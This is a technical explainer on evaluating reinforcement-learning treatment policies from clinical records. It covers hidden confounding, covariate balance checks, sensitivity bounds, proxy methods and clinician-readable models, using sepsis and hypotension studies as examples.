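Importance weights allow another check that doesn't require outcome data. Suppose doctors treat 80 of 100 older patients and 20 of 100 younger ones, so 80% of the treated patients are older. Dividing 1 by the probability of treatment gives each treated older patient a weight of 1.25 and each treated younger patient a weight of 5. After weighting, each age group counts as 100 patients among the treated, and likewise among the untreated. If treated and untreated patients still differed in age after weighting, the estimated probabilities would be wrong or the sample too small.

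Spear, Pope and Sebire applied this check in *Evaluating covariate balance for long time horizon Markov decision processes* (July 2026). They used sepsis data prepared as in earlier reinforcement learning studies, with up to 18 steps of 4 hours and 25 possible treatments. They estimated the behaviour policy with boosted decision trees and weighted each patient by 1 divided by the product of the probabilities of all treatments so far. At every step, they compared the weighted average of each feature between patients with different treatment sequences and divided the difference by its standard error. They looked for a result below the conventional threshold of 0.25, or at least below the unweighted result.

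With all 25 treatments, the result was never reliably below 0.25. Weighting improved the balance of the median feature for only the first three steps in the training data and the first two in the test data, which is 8 hours of a record that can last 72. The researchers then repeated the analysis with five fluid levels as the only treatments, and with shorter records:

| Longest record allowed | Steps with improved balance, 25 treatments | Steps with improved balance, five fluid levels |
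|---|---|---|
| 2 steps | 2 | 2 |
| 5 steps | 2 | 5 |
| 8 steps | 3 | 4 |
| 13 steps | 2 | 4 |
| 18 steps | 2 | 4 |

These figures are for test patients. When Spear and colleagues reduced the training data to the size of the test set, balance improved for the same number of steps as in the test set, so sample size explains at least part of the difference between the training and test results.

The researchers cannot tell whether the imbalance means that the sepsis studies are biased or that the metric stops working. Twenty-five treatments allow 625 sequences over two steps and 15,625 over three, so soon hardly any two patients share a sequence, and the weights become enormous. The weighted averages drifted further apart over time, but balance seemed to improve because the metric divides by the standard error, which grew even faster. Some variances were too large for the computer to store,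 so the researchers left those comparisons out. Including them would have made the false improvement look even larger.

The usual ways to control large weights made the problem worse, because at late steps they suggested good balance whether or not it existed. If the analyst caps the weights, nearly all of them eventually reach the cap, which has the same effect as not weighting at all. Dividing each weight by the average weight of everyone with the same treatment sequence has a similar result, because the weight of a patient who is the only one with her sequence is divided by itself and becomes 1.

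The imbalance is even harder to interpret because the metric divides by the standard error. In a large sample, sampling noise alone would give a perfectly balanced feature an average of about 0.8, so 0.25 is an unrealistic target. Spear and colleagues acknowledge that the threshold may not carry over from the measures it was developed for.

A more basic problem is that treatments change patients' later states. A vasopressor raises blood pressure, so patients who received different earlier treatments should have different blood pressures at later steps, even in a randomised trial with perfect weights. The derivation of the metric, however, assumes that later states carry no information about earlier treatments. Some of the imbalance after the first step could therefore be an effect of treatment.

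Spear and colleagues also present the metric as a test for hidden confounding, which is doubtful. Correct weights based on the recorded features will balance those features even if others are missing. In the hidden-severity world, all 1,000 patients have the same recorded state, so the balance is perfect, but the estimated treatment effect still has the wrong sign. Many published policy scores depend on an estimated behaviour policy and weights, and the study is best read as a warning about both in long sepsis records.

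### What longer records and outside knowledge add

Data from a second treatment period can distinguish the two worlds. After the first period, 165 treated and 100 untreated patients have not recovered. Suppose they are all still in the same recorded state, their severity has not changed, and the doctors choose treatments as before.

| Patients untreated in the second period | Recovery, hidden-severity world | Recovery, harmful-treatment world |
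|---|---|---|
| Treated in the first period | 46% | 80% |
| Untreated in the first period | 76% | 80% |

In the hidden-severity world, earlier treatment is a sign that a doctor thought the patient was severely ill, so it helps predict recovery even when the present state and treatment are known. This violates the Markov property. In the harmful-treatment world, the past does not improve the prediction once the present state and treatment are known.

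*Does the Markov Decision Process Fit the Data* (Shi, Wan and colleagues, 2020) presents a statistical test of whether the present state contains everything relevant to predicting the next one. One model predicts the next state from the present state and treatment, and another predicts the previous state and treatment from the present ones. If the present state contains everything relevant, the errors of the two models are unrelated. If the test finds a relationship, the analyst adds an earlier time step to the state and tests again.

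Shi and colleagues applied the test to eight weeks of hourly data on glucose, meals, exercise and insulin from six people with type 1 diabetes. It rejected the Markov property for states with one, two or three hours of history, but not four (p = 0.068). Of the ten history lengths they tried, four hours also produced the policy with the highest estimated value, −52.6 compared with −90.8 for one hour. In a tiger game like the one described earlier, the test usually rejected the Markov property even when the state included many past clues. When the state also included the tiger's true position, the test rejected the property only about as often as expected by chance.

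A test that rejects the Markov property doesn't identify the cause. Unrecorded frailty violates the property even if doctors never respond to it, and so does a drug whose effects outlast one step. The test can also miss a confounder. If a doctor reacts to something that lasts for only one period and leaves no other trace, the past contains no information about it, so the recorded data satisfy the Markov property even though the estimated treatment effect is wrong.

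Even longer records cannot show on their own that hidden confounding is present, because any set of records could have come from a world without it. In that world, each treatment depends only on the recorded history, and each outcome occurs as often as it did among recorded patients with the same history and treatment. For the table above, this would be a world where stopping the treatment after one period is dangerous. The second period rules out a world where the treatment is simply harmful, but not this one, so a clinician would have to judge whether such an effect of stopping is plausible.

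A randomised trial gives more direct evidence because doctors no longer choose who receives treatment. With 100 patients in each group, the estimated effect on recovery would have a standard error of about 6 percentage points. Treatment would raise the recovery rate by 12.5 points in the hidden-severity world and lower it by 13 in the harmful-treatment world, so even this small trial would very probably distinguish the two. Liu and colleagues also want prospective validation for any policy that comes from a learned patient model, along with limits based on uncertainty and clinical plausibility.

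## Estimating the model when a covariate is known to be missing

An analyst who cannot run a trial but knows that the records omit severity can still calculate how wrong the estimates might be. In the example with 1,000 patients, doctors treated half, and 67% of the treated and 80% of the untreated recovered. Nobody knows how many of the 500 untreated patients would have recovered with treatment. If none would have, treating everyone would produce 335 recoveries, and if all would have, 835. The recovery rate therefore lies between 33.5% and 83.5% if doctors treat everyone and, by the same reasoning, between 40% and 90% if they treat nobody.

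These bounds assume nothing about the hidden covariate, but they are too wide to rank the two options. The effect of treatment could be anywhere from −56.5 to +43.5 percentage points. For a yes-or-no outcome, this interval is always 100 points wide and includes zero, no matter how many patients there are. The economist Charles Manski published bounds of this kind in 1990. Repeated decisions make these bounds even less useful. If doctors treat half of the patients at each of three steps, only one patient in eight is treated every time, and the interval for an always-treat policy is 87.5 points wide.

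### Limiting the strength of the confounder

To narrow the bounds, the analyst has to assume that the hidden covariate influenced the doctors only up to a point. Kallus and Zhou (2020), in *Confounding-Robust Policy Evaluation in Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement Learning*, state the limit in terms of odds:

1/Γ ≤ (odds of treatment given s and u) / (odds of treatment given s alone) ≤ Γ

With Γ = 1, there is no hidden confounding. In the example, doctors treat 80% of severe patients (odds of 4) and 20% of mild ones (odds of 1/4). The overall odds of treatment are 1, so the true Γ is 4. The limit on the odds also limits the importance weights. When doctors treat half of all patients, each patient's correct weight lies between 1 + 1/Γ and 1 + Γ, or between 1.25 and 5 for Γ = 4.

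The 500 treated patients have to represent all 1,000, so their weights must add up to 1,000. To find the highest possible recovery under treatment, the analyst gives the lowest weight to the 165 who did not recover. They then count as 165 × 1.25, or about 206 patients, which leaves 794 recoveries. The other bounds follow in the same way:

| Γ | Share of any hidden group that doctors may treat | Recovery if doctors treat everyone | Recovery if they treat nobody |
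|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 67% | 80% |
| 1.5 | 40–60% | 58.8–72.5% | 75.0–83.3% |
| 2 | 33–67% | 50.5–75.3% | 70.0–85.0% |
| 4 | 20–80% | 41.9–79.4% | 50.0–87.5% |
| No limit | 0–100% | 33.5–83.5% | 40.0–90.0% |

The true values, 77.5% and 65%, lie within the bounds for Γ = 4 but not for Γ = 2. An analyst who assumed Γ = 1.5 would get two intervals that don't overlap and would wrongly conclude that withholding treatment is better. The intervals first touch at Γ = 1.65, where doctors treat between 38% and 62% of any hidden group.

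Nobody can estimate Γ from the records alone, because the hidden covariate is not in them. Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues (2020), in *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding*, recommend asking the doctors who make the decisions. A doctor can say what share of patients with the same chart she would treat if they looked very ill, and what share if they looked well, which is easier than giving an odds ratio. Researchers can check her answer about severity against clinical notes, but they can't do this for other covariates that nobody wrote down, and Γ has to cover all the hidden covariates together.

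It is often easier to work backwards and report the Γ at which the conclusion changes. Here an analyst would ask the doctors whether unrecorded signs ever move their treatment rate outside 38% to 62%. If they do, the records do not support the claim that treatment is harmful.

### Bounds for a sequence of decisions

Namkoong and colleagues compare the odds of treatment between two hidden groups, so on their scale the example's Γ is 4 divided by 1/4, or 16. A value of Γ from one paper therefore can't be used in the other's formula.

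They also show how quickly a small amount of confounding builds up. In their example, half of the patients have a hidden advantage and always do well, while the other half always do badly. Treatment has no effect. With Γ = 2 on their scale, doctors treat 59% of the first group and 41% of the second at each step. After 14 steps, the patients who received treatment every time are 128 times as likely to have the advantage as not. Off-policy evaluation would estimate a success rate of 99% for always treating and 1% for never treating, although the true rate is 50% for both.

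Namkoong and colleagues therefore assume that hidden covariates affected only one decision, at a known step. Their example is the first dose of antibiotics in sepsis. An emergency physician told them that unrecorded factors often influence this decision. For instance, an undiagnosed heart condition can delay the diagnosis. They assume that the team follows standard protocols after the first dose. This assumption is less convincing for fluids and vasopressors, which doctors adjust repeatedly at the bedside.

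The lower bound comes from a regression of the outcome on the patient's history in which errors count Γ times as much when the outcome is worse than predicted. In the worked example with Γ = 2, this lowers the predicted recovery rate of untreated patients, had they been treated, from 67% to 50%. The overall lower bound is the average of 67% and 50%, about 59%. A cruder bound divides every good outcome by Γ and multiplies every bad one by Γ, without requiring the weights to add up to the right number of patients.

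The two methods performed very differently in a test on Oberst and Sontag's sepsis simulator. The test compared two policies that differed only in whether they gave antibiotics at the first of up to five steps. The simulated doctors' choice was confounded with a Γ of 5, or roughly 69% compared with 31%. The regression method correctly ranked antibiotics first for any assumed Γ up to 5.6, while the cruder bound stopped separating the policies at 1.75, well below the true value.

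In a second simulation, of speech therapy for children with autism, the ordinary estimate was higher for the worse of two treatment plans. The lower bound showed that confounding alone could explain the apparent advantage. Namkoong and colleagues found that beyond about ten steps, too few patients' treatments matched the policy to give reliable estimates. A different method would be needed if a handful of decisions were confounded instead of one.

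Kallus and Zhou allow confounding at every decision, but they require the mix of hidden patient types in each recorded state to be the same under the new policy as it was under the doctors. The condition holds for a factor that arises afresh at each step. They say it also holds for fixed characteristics such as socio-economic status, but this is doubtful whenever the characteristic affects the patient's course, because the mix among survivors then depends on the policy, as with the frail and robust patients earlier.

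Their method also estimates the long-run average reward in a process that keeps returning to the same states. This setting suits a chronic condition such as diabetes better than a hospital stay that ends in discharge or death. They proved that with enough data their bounds are the narrowest possible under these assumptions, but they tested the bounds only on small artificial problems.

### Using indirect traces of the missing covariate

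Bounds always leave a range. If the records contain indirect signs of the missing covariate, called proxies, the analyst can sometimes recover a single number. Suppose each patient in the example had one reading yesterday and one today, both before treatment. Each reading is poor in 80% of severe patients and 20% of mild ones, and its only connection with the other reading, the treatment and recovery is through severity. For the 500 treated patients the analyst then has these counts:

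| Treated patients | Poor reading today | Good reading today | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor reading yesterday | 260 | 80 | 211 |
| Good reading yesterday | 80 | 80 | 124 |

She looks for a number h for each of today's readings that gives the right number of recoveries in both rows:

260 × h(poor) + 80 × h(good) = 211

80 × h(poor) + 80 × h(good) = 124

The solution is h(poor) = 0.483 and h(good) = 1.067. Like the bridge values for missing rewards, these numbers are correct only on average. Half of the 1,000 patients have a poor reading today, so the estimate for treating everyone is 500 × 0.483 + 500 × 1.067 = 775 recoveries, which is the correct rate of 77.5%. The analyst reaches this estimate without learning who was severely ill.

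Venkatesh and Malikopoulos extended this idea to a sequence of treatments in December 2025. Their procedure has four steps:

1. For each treatment, estimate how often each present state follows each earlier one, and arrange these probabilities in a matrix.
2. Invert the matrix, which is the general form of solving the two equations above, and chain the results over time to obtain the distribution of rewards under the new policy.
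3. Put the corrected reward into the Bellman equation, together with a transition model of the ordinary kind.
4. Fit the values and the transition model jointly, so that treatments with higher values are the ones doctors chose more often.

Two of the conditions concern the data. The data must include an extra observation that serves as a proxy at the first step, as yesterday's reading did above. The hidden covariate must also persist, because earlier readings carry no information about something that changes at random at every step. Kallus and Zhou's condition is easiest to meet when the covariate does change at random at every step, so an analyst needs to know whether the missing covariate persists before choosing a method.

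The third condition is that the matrices are invertible, which is a serious problem for the derivation because one of them has no inverse whenever the hidden profile can take more than one value. This matrix links the observed states to the full states, which combine what is observed with the hidden profile. The simulation in the paper has four observed states and two profiles, so there are eight full states, and the matrix has eight rows and four columns. The simulation results may still be right, but the theorem does not explain them.

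The procedure also corrects only the reward. The transition model in step 3 is still an average over the patients whom doctors chose to treat, with the same weights that caused the original error. In a system like the AI Clinician, where survival and death are states, most of the confounding would remain. The uncorrected transition model may be one reason why the policy's gain in reward was only 1.4%, an estimate from 1,000 simulated episodes that was reported without a margin of error.

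In October 2026, Liao and colleagues proposed a way to correct the transitions as well, by combining datasets from several sources. One source might contain proxies and another an instrument, a variable that influences the choice of treatment but has no other connection with the outcome. The analyst must know which mechanisms are the same in every source. The proxies must also be informative enough about the hidden covariate, a requirement that generalizes the invertibility condition.

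### When the covariate is in the training data but not at the bedside

Sometimes the covariate is missing only when the policy is in use. Doctors' notes may be available for past patients but not in time for the next decision, or the law may forbid a tool from using a patient's income. Kim, Santacatterina and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Runtime Confounding*, point out that analysts commonly delete such covariates from the training data, which creates a hidden confounder unnecessarily. They keep the covariate and use it in only one part of the importance weight:

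weight at each step = π_e(a | what the tool will know) / π_b(a | everything recorded)

Weights of this kind gave the correct 65% for the never-treat policy earlier. For the treat-everyone policy they give (1.25 × 240 + 5 × 95) / 1,000, or 77.5%, even though the policy never uses severity. With a transition model, the analyst can do the equivalent by keeping severity in the simulated patient's state and withholding it from the policy.

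The correction removes the bias, but the covariate is still unknown when a patient is treated. Suppose treatment lowered the recovery rate of mild patients from 90% to 85% and still raised that of severe patients from 40% to 60%. A doctor who knew the severity would treat only the severe patients, and 75% of all patients would recover. A tool without that information could do no better than recommend treating everyone, and 72.5% would recover. Kim and colleagues estimate this gap by learning one policy with the covariate and another without it on half of the data, then comparing the two on the other half. A hospital can use the estimate to decide whether collecting the covariate is worth the cost.

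In their synthetic data, with 8,000 patients and five steps, deleting the covariates produced worse policies as confounding grew, and confidence intervals that mostly missed the true value. The corrected method stayed close to a policy with all the information. When Kim and colleagues withheld a cognitive test score, the disease subtype and four biomarkers in a simulator of Alzheimer's disease, however, the policies with and without the correction did about equally well. Knowing the subtype at the bedside improved the outcome by about 6 points on the simulator's scale, while each of the other five covariates added almost nothing. Yet their procedure selected the subtype for collection in only 59% of repetitions, even when it was free.

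The method assumes that the training data include every covariate that influenced both the doctors' decisions and the outcome. It also assumes that some patients of every kind received each treatment. If doctors had treated every severe patient, the records would not show how severe patients do without treatment.

### Learning from what clinicians chose

Doctors' choices may contain information about how treatments work. If experienced doctors always give one drug and never another to similar patients, the first is probably better. *Bayesian Inverse Transition Learning* (Benac, Sharma and colleagues, 2024; presented at AISTATS 2026) uses such choices to estimate transition probabilities where data are scarce.

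They assume that the reward is known and that doctors choose only treatments whose value is within a margin ε of the best. In every recorded state, the transition model then has to satisfy two constraints:

Q(s, a treatment doctors gave) − Q(s, a treatment they never gave) ≥ ε

|Q(s, one treatment they gave) − Q(s, another they gave)| ≤ ε

The algorithm starts from the probabilities estimated from counts and looks for the closest set that meets the constraints. Future values depend on these probabilities, so the algorithm holds the values fixed while it solves for new probabilities, then updates the values and repeats. The Bayesian version produces many transition models that satisfy the constraints, and the spread among them measures the remaining uncertainty.

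The constraints can override a lot of data. In the earlier example of state A, the counts from 500 recorded treatments gave the vasopressor a value of 57.5 and fluid a value of about 47.4. Doctors used both, so with ε = 5 the algorithm would have to change the probabilities until the two values differed by no more than 5.

Benac and colleagues tested the method on intensive-care patients with low blood pressure from MIMIC-IV. The resulting policy chose a treatment acceptable under the constraints in 100% of states, compared with 52% for a policy based on simple counts. The constraints require the model to favour treatments that doctors gave, so this result is mostly a check that the constraints work, not evidence that patients would do better.

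The artificial environments are more informative because the true probabilities are known. The share of states with an acceptable choice rose from 37% to 65% in one kind of environment and from 43% to 76% in the other, but the total error in the transition probabilities fell by only about 3% and 8%. The method mainly improves the ranking of treatments, so its roll-outs may be hardly more accurate than before. The simulated experts in these tests were also near-optimal by design.

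Suppose instead that all doctors make the same mistake. In some state they always give fluid, and 70% of patients survive. A vasopressor would save 80%, but nobody has tried it. On the scale from −100 to +100, fluid is worth 40 and the vasopressor 60. The first constraint with ε = 5 limits the vasopressor to 35, or 67.5% survival. This limit applies to every model that the Bayesian version produces, so every model wrongly ranks fluid above the vasopressor, and more records of the same practice would not change that. With simple counts, the analyst would at least see that there were no data on the vasopressor.

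If the data recorded one use of the vasopressor, it would count as a treatment that doctors gave, and estimated survival with it would have to lie between 67.5% and 72.5%. That range still excludes the true value. Tuning ε does not reveal the error, because Benac and colleagues choose the value that best matches the treatment choices in held-out data, where doctors make the same mistake.

A missing covariate can violate the assumption even if the doctors are perfect. In the version of the example where treatment harms mild patients, ideal doctors would treat every severe patient and no mild ones. With severity missing from the records, both choices would appear in the same state, so the model would have to assign them almost equal values. But treating everyone leads to 72.5% recovery and treating nobody to 65%, a difference of 15 on the scale from −100 to +100. Benac and colleagues acknowledge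 that their method is limited to fully observed states.

The reward must also match the doctors' aims. If doctors withdraw vasopressors from dying patients for comfort but the reward counts only survival, the algorithm will treat the withdrawal as evidence that stopping the drug helps patients survive.

The assumption is most useful where good evidence already supports what doctors do. For example, if doctors always give insulin at a certain glucose level, a model in which insulin raises glucose would break the constraints. The assumption is much harder to defend in sepsis, where the right balance of fluid and vasopressors is still disputed. Doctors learn partly from watching their own patients, and what they see is confounded in the same way as the records.

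## Patient models that clinicians can read

Doctors' recorded choices are one way to bring clinical knowledge into a transition model. Another is to let clinicians read the estimated relationships and reject those that contradict what they know. An *inspectable model* is one whose learned relationships a clinician can read and question directly. To question a relationship, she needs four pieces of information, shown here for the example with hidden severity:

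| Information | In the example | Question for the clinician |
|---|---|---|
| Direction | Treatment lowers recovery | Does this contradict physiology or trials? |
| Size | 13 percentage points | Is this too large for such a treatment? |
| Patients behind it | 500 treated, 500 untreated | Would I have treated these patients alike? |
| Features left out | Anything outside the recorded state | Did one of them influence the doctors' choice? |

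The last row is the hardest because features that nobody recorded don't appear in any model. To find them, the clinician has to compare the features in the model with the information she herself considers before treating a patient.

### How asthma came to look protective

In the mid-1990s, a research project compared ways of predicting which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. One program that learned readable rules found that patients with asthma were less likely to die. Caruana, Lou and colleagues explain in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015) that the pattern was real. Hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, where treatment lowered their death rate below that of pneumonia patients in general. The prediction was correct as long as asthmatic patients received that care, but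 a hospital that used it to decide whom to admit would have sent them home.

Neural networks were the most accurate method in the project. On one dataset their AUC was 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. (The AUC is the probability that a patient who died had a higher predicted risk than one who survived.) Both methods had wrongly learned that asthma lowers the risk of death. The researchers knew how to correct this in a network, for example by removing the asthma feature, but they could not tell what similar errors the networks had learned. They therefore chose logistic regression, in which they could correct the error by changing the weight for asthma.

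Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues fitted a more flexible readable model to 14,199 patients from the same project. It was a generalised additive model with some pairs of features:

log odds of death = β₀ + Σ f_j(x_j) + Σ f_jk(x_j, x_k)

Each f_j is a curve for one feature, which a clinician can inspect on its own, and each f_jk is a heat map for a pair of features. A value of +1 multiplies the odds of death by about 2.7. A hypothetical asthma term of −0.5 would lower a patient's risk from the average of 10.9% to 6.9%. The researchers also refitted the model to 100 resampled datasets and drew error bars around each curve, which show where the curve depends on few patients.

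Asthma again appeared protective, as did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients, too, received earlier and more aggressive care. The conference abstract *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* adds that the neural network from the 1990s had probably learned the same thing about chest pain. Nobody noticed at the time because the rule-learning program had produced no rules about it. A readable model can therefore fail to reveal errors in an opaque model trained on the same data.

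The curves also revealed an oddity in how heart rates were recorded. For 91% of patients the heart rate was 0, a code for "not measured or assumed normal", and no recorded values fell between 40 and 120, so the curve in that range was based on no patients. Other patterns in the curves are harder to explain. The predicted risk jumps at ages 67 and 86, perhaps because of retirement, differences in how doctors treat the very old, or chance. *Interpretability, Then What?* (2022), which describes a tool for editing such curves, says that finding the true effect of age would take further causal experiments and analysis.

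That tool repairs the asthma error by setting the term to zero, which gives asthmatic patients an average risk. This is a cautious edit, since their risk without intensive care may be well above average. *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (2018) suggests adding the missing care as a feature and refitting the model, after which asthma would probably appear to increase risk. This repair is better because it addresses the cause of the error, but it requires records of the care and, for comparison, some asthmatic patients who did not receive it.

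Editing a transition model has wider effects. Suppose a clinician reads the table for state A in the first worked example and suspects that doctors gave the vasopressor to patients with better prospects. She replaces the vasopressor's probabilities with those for fluid. The value of state A falls from 57.5 to 44, and predicted mortality rises from about 21% to 28%. The Bellman update passes the lower value on to every state from which patients can reach A, so recommendations may change in states she never looked at.

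### From 102,844 time points to 19 decision regions

The AI Clinician has 18,750 combinations of state and treatment, too many for anyone to read. In *An interpretable RL framework for pre-deployment modeling in ICU hypotension management*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022) reduced a similar problem to 19 states and four treatments, or 76 combinations. They built the model around *decision regions*, groups of similar patient states in which clinicians chose different treatments. The model does not address decisions where all clinicians chose the same treatment, because the records contain no alternative to compare.

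The data came from 15,653 intensive-care stays in MIMIC-III, divided into hourly steps for up to 72 hours. Every patient had at least three readings of mean arterial pressure (the average pressure in the arteries) below 65 mmHg. The treatment categories were no treatment, fluids, vasopressors, or both fluids and vasopressors, and did not include doses. The training data contained 102,844 time points with mean arterial pressure below 65 mmHg.

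The first step was to learn which patients are similar. A classifier picked the 20 features that best predicted the doctors' treatment, and clinicians added others that they considered important. The similarity of two patient states x and x′ is

k(x, x′) = exp(−‖w ⊙ x − w ⊙ x′‖²)

where w multiplies each feature by its own weight. The algorithm adjusts the weights so that this similarity predicts the doctors' treatments as well as possible. Suppose two patients differ only in lactate, by half a standard deviation. If lactate has a weight of 1, their similarity is exp(−0.25), or 0.78. If the weight is 0.3, it is 0.98. Zhang and colleagues counted patients as neighbours from 0.95 upwards.

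Features that doctors acted on therefore get high weights. This is a sensible guard against confounding, because a confounder has to influence treatment. However, a feature that affects only the patient's course gets a low weight, so patients with quite different prospects can count as neighbours.

In the second step, the algorithm looked for time points where at least two treatments had each been given to 20 or more neighbours. It put all of these decision points into one group, then repeatedly split any group in which the average of any feature differed by more than 1, apparently measured in standard deviations, between patients with different treatments. This limit is loose, since a group would pass even if treated patients had an average lactate 0.9 standard deviations higher than untreated ones. The algorithm also split groups that more than 20% of patient courses left and re-entered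 within three time steps, because otherwise a policy could appear to keep patients moving between groups forever without reaching death or discharge.

In the third step, the researchers shortened each patient's record to a series of visits to decision regions, ending in survival or death. They merged consecutive hours in one region into a single visit and dropped hours outside the regions. They then counted transitions with the same formula as the AI Clinician and computed a policy by value iteration, which repeats the Bellman update until the values settle. They did this for three rewards, one based on survival, one on the mortality observed for each region and treatment, and one on blood pressure.

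The third step combined all the treatments a patient received during a visit into one, which could mislead a reader of the finished table. Suppose 100 patients receive fluid on entering a region. Blood pressure recovers in 60 of them and they leave, while the other 40 stay and also get a vasopressor. The table then lists 60 patients under "fluids only" and 40 under "both". The 40 patients for whom fluid alone failed count against the combination, although doctors started all 100 on the same treatment. A clinician would notice this only if she knew how the researchers had defined a visit.

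### What clinicians changed and questioned

For each region, clinicians could see the average of the main clinical measurements, the expected change in each after every treatment, and the probability of moving to each of the other regions. The inspection focused on regions with mortality of at least 10% where at least two treatments had each been given to ten or more patients. Ten patients is a small sample for estimating mortality. If three of them die, the estimate is 30%, with a standard error of about 14 percentage points.

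The clinicians' comments first led to changes in the model itself. An earlier version, described in *Identifying Decision Points for Safe and Interpretable Reinforcement Learning in Hypotension Treatment* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2021), had 111 features and 33 regions and defined low blood pressure as a systolic pressure under 90 mmHg. After several rounds of feedback, the final version had additional features and covered only time points with a mean arterial pressure below 65 mmHg.

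The team then examined regions where the policies and the doctors disagreed:

| Region | Patients | Doctors' choices | Learned recommendation | Question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Borderline low pressure, otherwise unremarkable | Vasopressor, with or without fluid | No treatment, under two of three rewards | Do doctors react too much to blood pressure alone? |
| 6 and 7 | Already on high doses of vasopressor and, in region 6, fluid | Vasopressor, with or without fluid | Both | Would more fluid enter the lungs, or more vasopressor do harm? |
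| 17 and 18 | Lowest pressure, high lactate | Divided | No treatment, under two of three rewards | Does treatment really make no difference to patients this ill? |

In regions 6 and 7, clinicians had a medical reason to hesitate, which carried little weight in the model. For regions 17 and 18, Zhang and colleagues suggest that most patients do badly whatever doctors do, so the model estimates little benefit from treatment. Hidden severity is another possible explanation, because doctors may have treated the patients who looked worst within each region.

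The same doubt applies to the policies as a whole. The doctors' most common choice included a vasopressor in 10 of the 19 regions, but the learned policies recommended one in only 7 or 8. Zhang and colleagues find this plausible, since other studies have found that fluids may be overused and many intensive-care doctors now favour restraint. However, hidden severity would produce the same restraint, so reviewers could miss an error because it agrees with current medical opinion.

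To find out why doctors had departed from the recommendations, the researchers picked 50 patients and read the progress notes from around the time of the disagreement. The notes contained general plans, such as to reduce the vasopressor as tolerated or follow the lactate, but no reasons for the particular treatment, so the researchers had to ask other clinicians for possible explanations. Notes may still help an analyst judge how ill a patient was, as the earlier check on hidden severity requires.

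### What the policy scores add

Zhang and colleagues scored the policies on held-out patients by weighted importance sampling:

| Policy | Score | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| Current practice | −0.67 | 1,000 |
| Reward based on blood pressure | −0.44 | 771 |
| Reward based on observed mortality | −0.48 | 785 |
| Reward based on survival | −0.30 | 705 |

Under current practice all the weights are equal, so the effective sample size is the number of patients, apparently about 1,000 in each sample. The learned policies had effective sample sizes 70% to 79% as large, a far higher share than in Rhee's stroke study. Decision regions help because they leave few decisions per patient, so each weight is a product of few factors. But the researchers also capped the largest weights, which raises the effective sample size and adds bias. Patients who never entered a decision region also raise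 it, because they have a weight of 1 under every policy, but they provide no evidence about any recommendation.

The scores are hard to interpret as a benefit to patients. They combine a penalty of up to 1 for low blood pressure at each step with a penalty of 1 for death. About 11% of patients died, so preventing every death would raise the average score by only about 0.11. The survival-based policy gained 0.37, so most of that gain must come from the blood pressure penalty. A separate analysis estimated a lactate reduction of 0.08 under two of the policies and 0.06 under current practice, but included no margin of error.

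The researchers attribute part of the gain to the clinicians' feedback, because an earlier version had improved on current practice by only 0.15. However, current practice itself scored −1.11 in the 2021 paper and −0.67 in 2022, so the patients or the scoring must have changed between the versions. The feedback may well have improved the policy, but comparing these scores is not a reliable way to tell. Zhang and colleagues say that they do not claim the policies are correct, and that some regions may still contain unmeasured confounders.

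### Additive rewards, physiology and causal graphs

*Extracting Expert's Goals by What-if Interpretable Modeling* (Chang, Adam and colleagues, 2021) uses a readable reward to describe what doctors are trying to achieve. The method predicts a patient's next state under each possible treatment, then fits a reward that would explain the doctors' choices. The reward is additive, with one curve for the next blood pressure, one for the next lactate, and so on. The transition model behind these predictions is a neural network that clinicians cannot read, and its estimates are valid only if there are no hidden confounders.

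Chang and colleagues compared reward functions made of curves with ones made of straight lines on 9,404 intensive-care stays. The two versions matched the doctors' treatments almost equally often, 74.7% of the time with curves and 74.8% with lines, but implied opposite goals. With curves, the reward rose once mean arterial pressure exceeded 65 and fell when lactate exceeded 2, as a clinician would expect. With lines, the reward increased with higher lactate and lower systolic pressure. The researchers think that when a line cannot fit one feature, the sign of another is reversed to compensate.

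A strange relationship can therefore come from the form of a readable model rather than a gap in the records. Curves have artefacts too, and Chang and colleagues' curves also rewarded a systolic pressure of around 200 and low blood oxygen, neither of which a doctor would aim for.

A model can also build in known physiology. In their sepsis study, Nanayakkara and colleagues estimated hidden properties of each patient's circulation, including the resistance of the blood vessels and the stroke volume, which is the blood that the heart pumps per beat. Fixed equations convert these properties into predicted blood pressures. For example,

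mean arterial pressure = stroke volume × heart rate × resistance / 60

The units are familiar to clinicians, and biased data cannot alter the equations. However, a neural network predicts how treatment changes the hidden properties, so the effect of a vasopressor remains opaque. The equations also do not determine all the properties. At 100 beats per minute, a stroke volume of 60 ml with a resistance of 0.6 gives a pressure of 60 mmHg, and so does 30 ml with a resistance of 1.2. If the elasticity of the arteries, which the model calls capacitance, is also halved in the second case, the systolic and diastolic pressures are identical too.

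This ambiguity matters for treatment because the first patient has relaxed vessels and may need a vasopressor, while the second has too little blood leaving the heart and may need fluid. Nanayakkara and colleagues acknowledge that not all properties are identifiable. They use the patient's history and fixed baselines to improve the estimates, but a clinician who reads "low resistance" cannot be sure that the data support it.

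Modelling physiology also does not make up for decisions missing from the data. The learned policies regularly recommended vasopressors for patients close to death, whereas clinicians gave them about 40% of the time, and much less often in the last ten hours. Nanayakkara and colleagues attribute the difference partly to comfort-care decisions that the training data did not record.

The recent work closest to a readable transition model is a system for dementia care. *Causal Reinforcement Learning based Agent-Patient Interaction with Clinical Domain Knowledge* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes an algorithm that learns a causal graph, in which arrows connect a robot's actions with the patient's behavioural states. The system uses the graph to compute a policy, which earned more reward than model-free methods. A clinician can dispute an arrow more easily than thousands of network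 weights. But an arrow shows only the direction of influence, so she also needs to know the size of the effect and how many patients the estimate is based on. If a hidden confounder influenced both the action and the patient's state, the algorithm may draw an arrow where there is no effect.

### Reading a model and explaining its output

*The role of explainability in creating trustworthy artificial intelligence for health care* (2020) distinguishes models that serve as their own explanation from post-hoc explanations, which are added to a model afterwards. In Zhang and colleagues' system, the clinician reads the same transition table that the computer uses to calculate the policy. If she corrects a probability, the policy changes accordingly. A post-hoc explanation is separate from the model, so it may misdescribe how the model works even when its medical content is correct.

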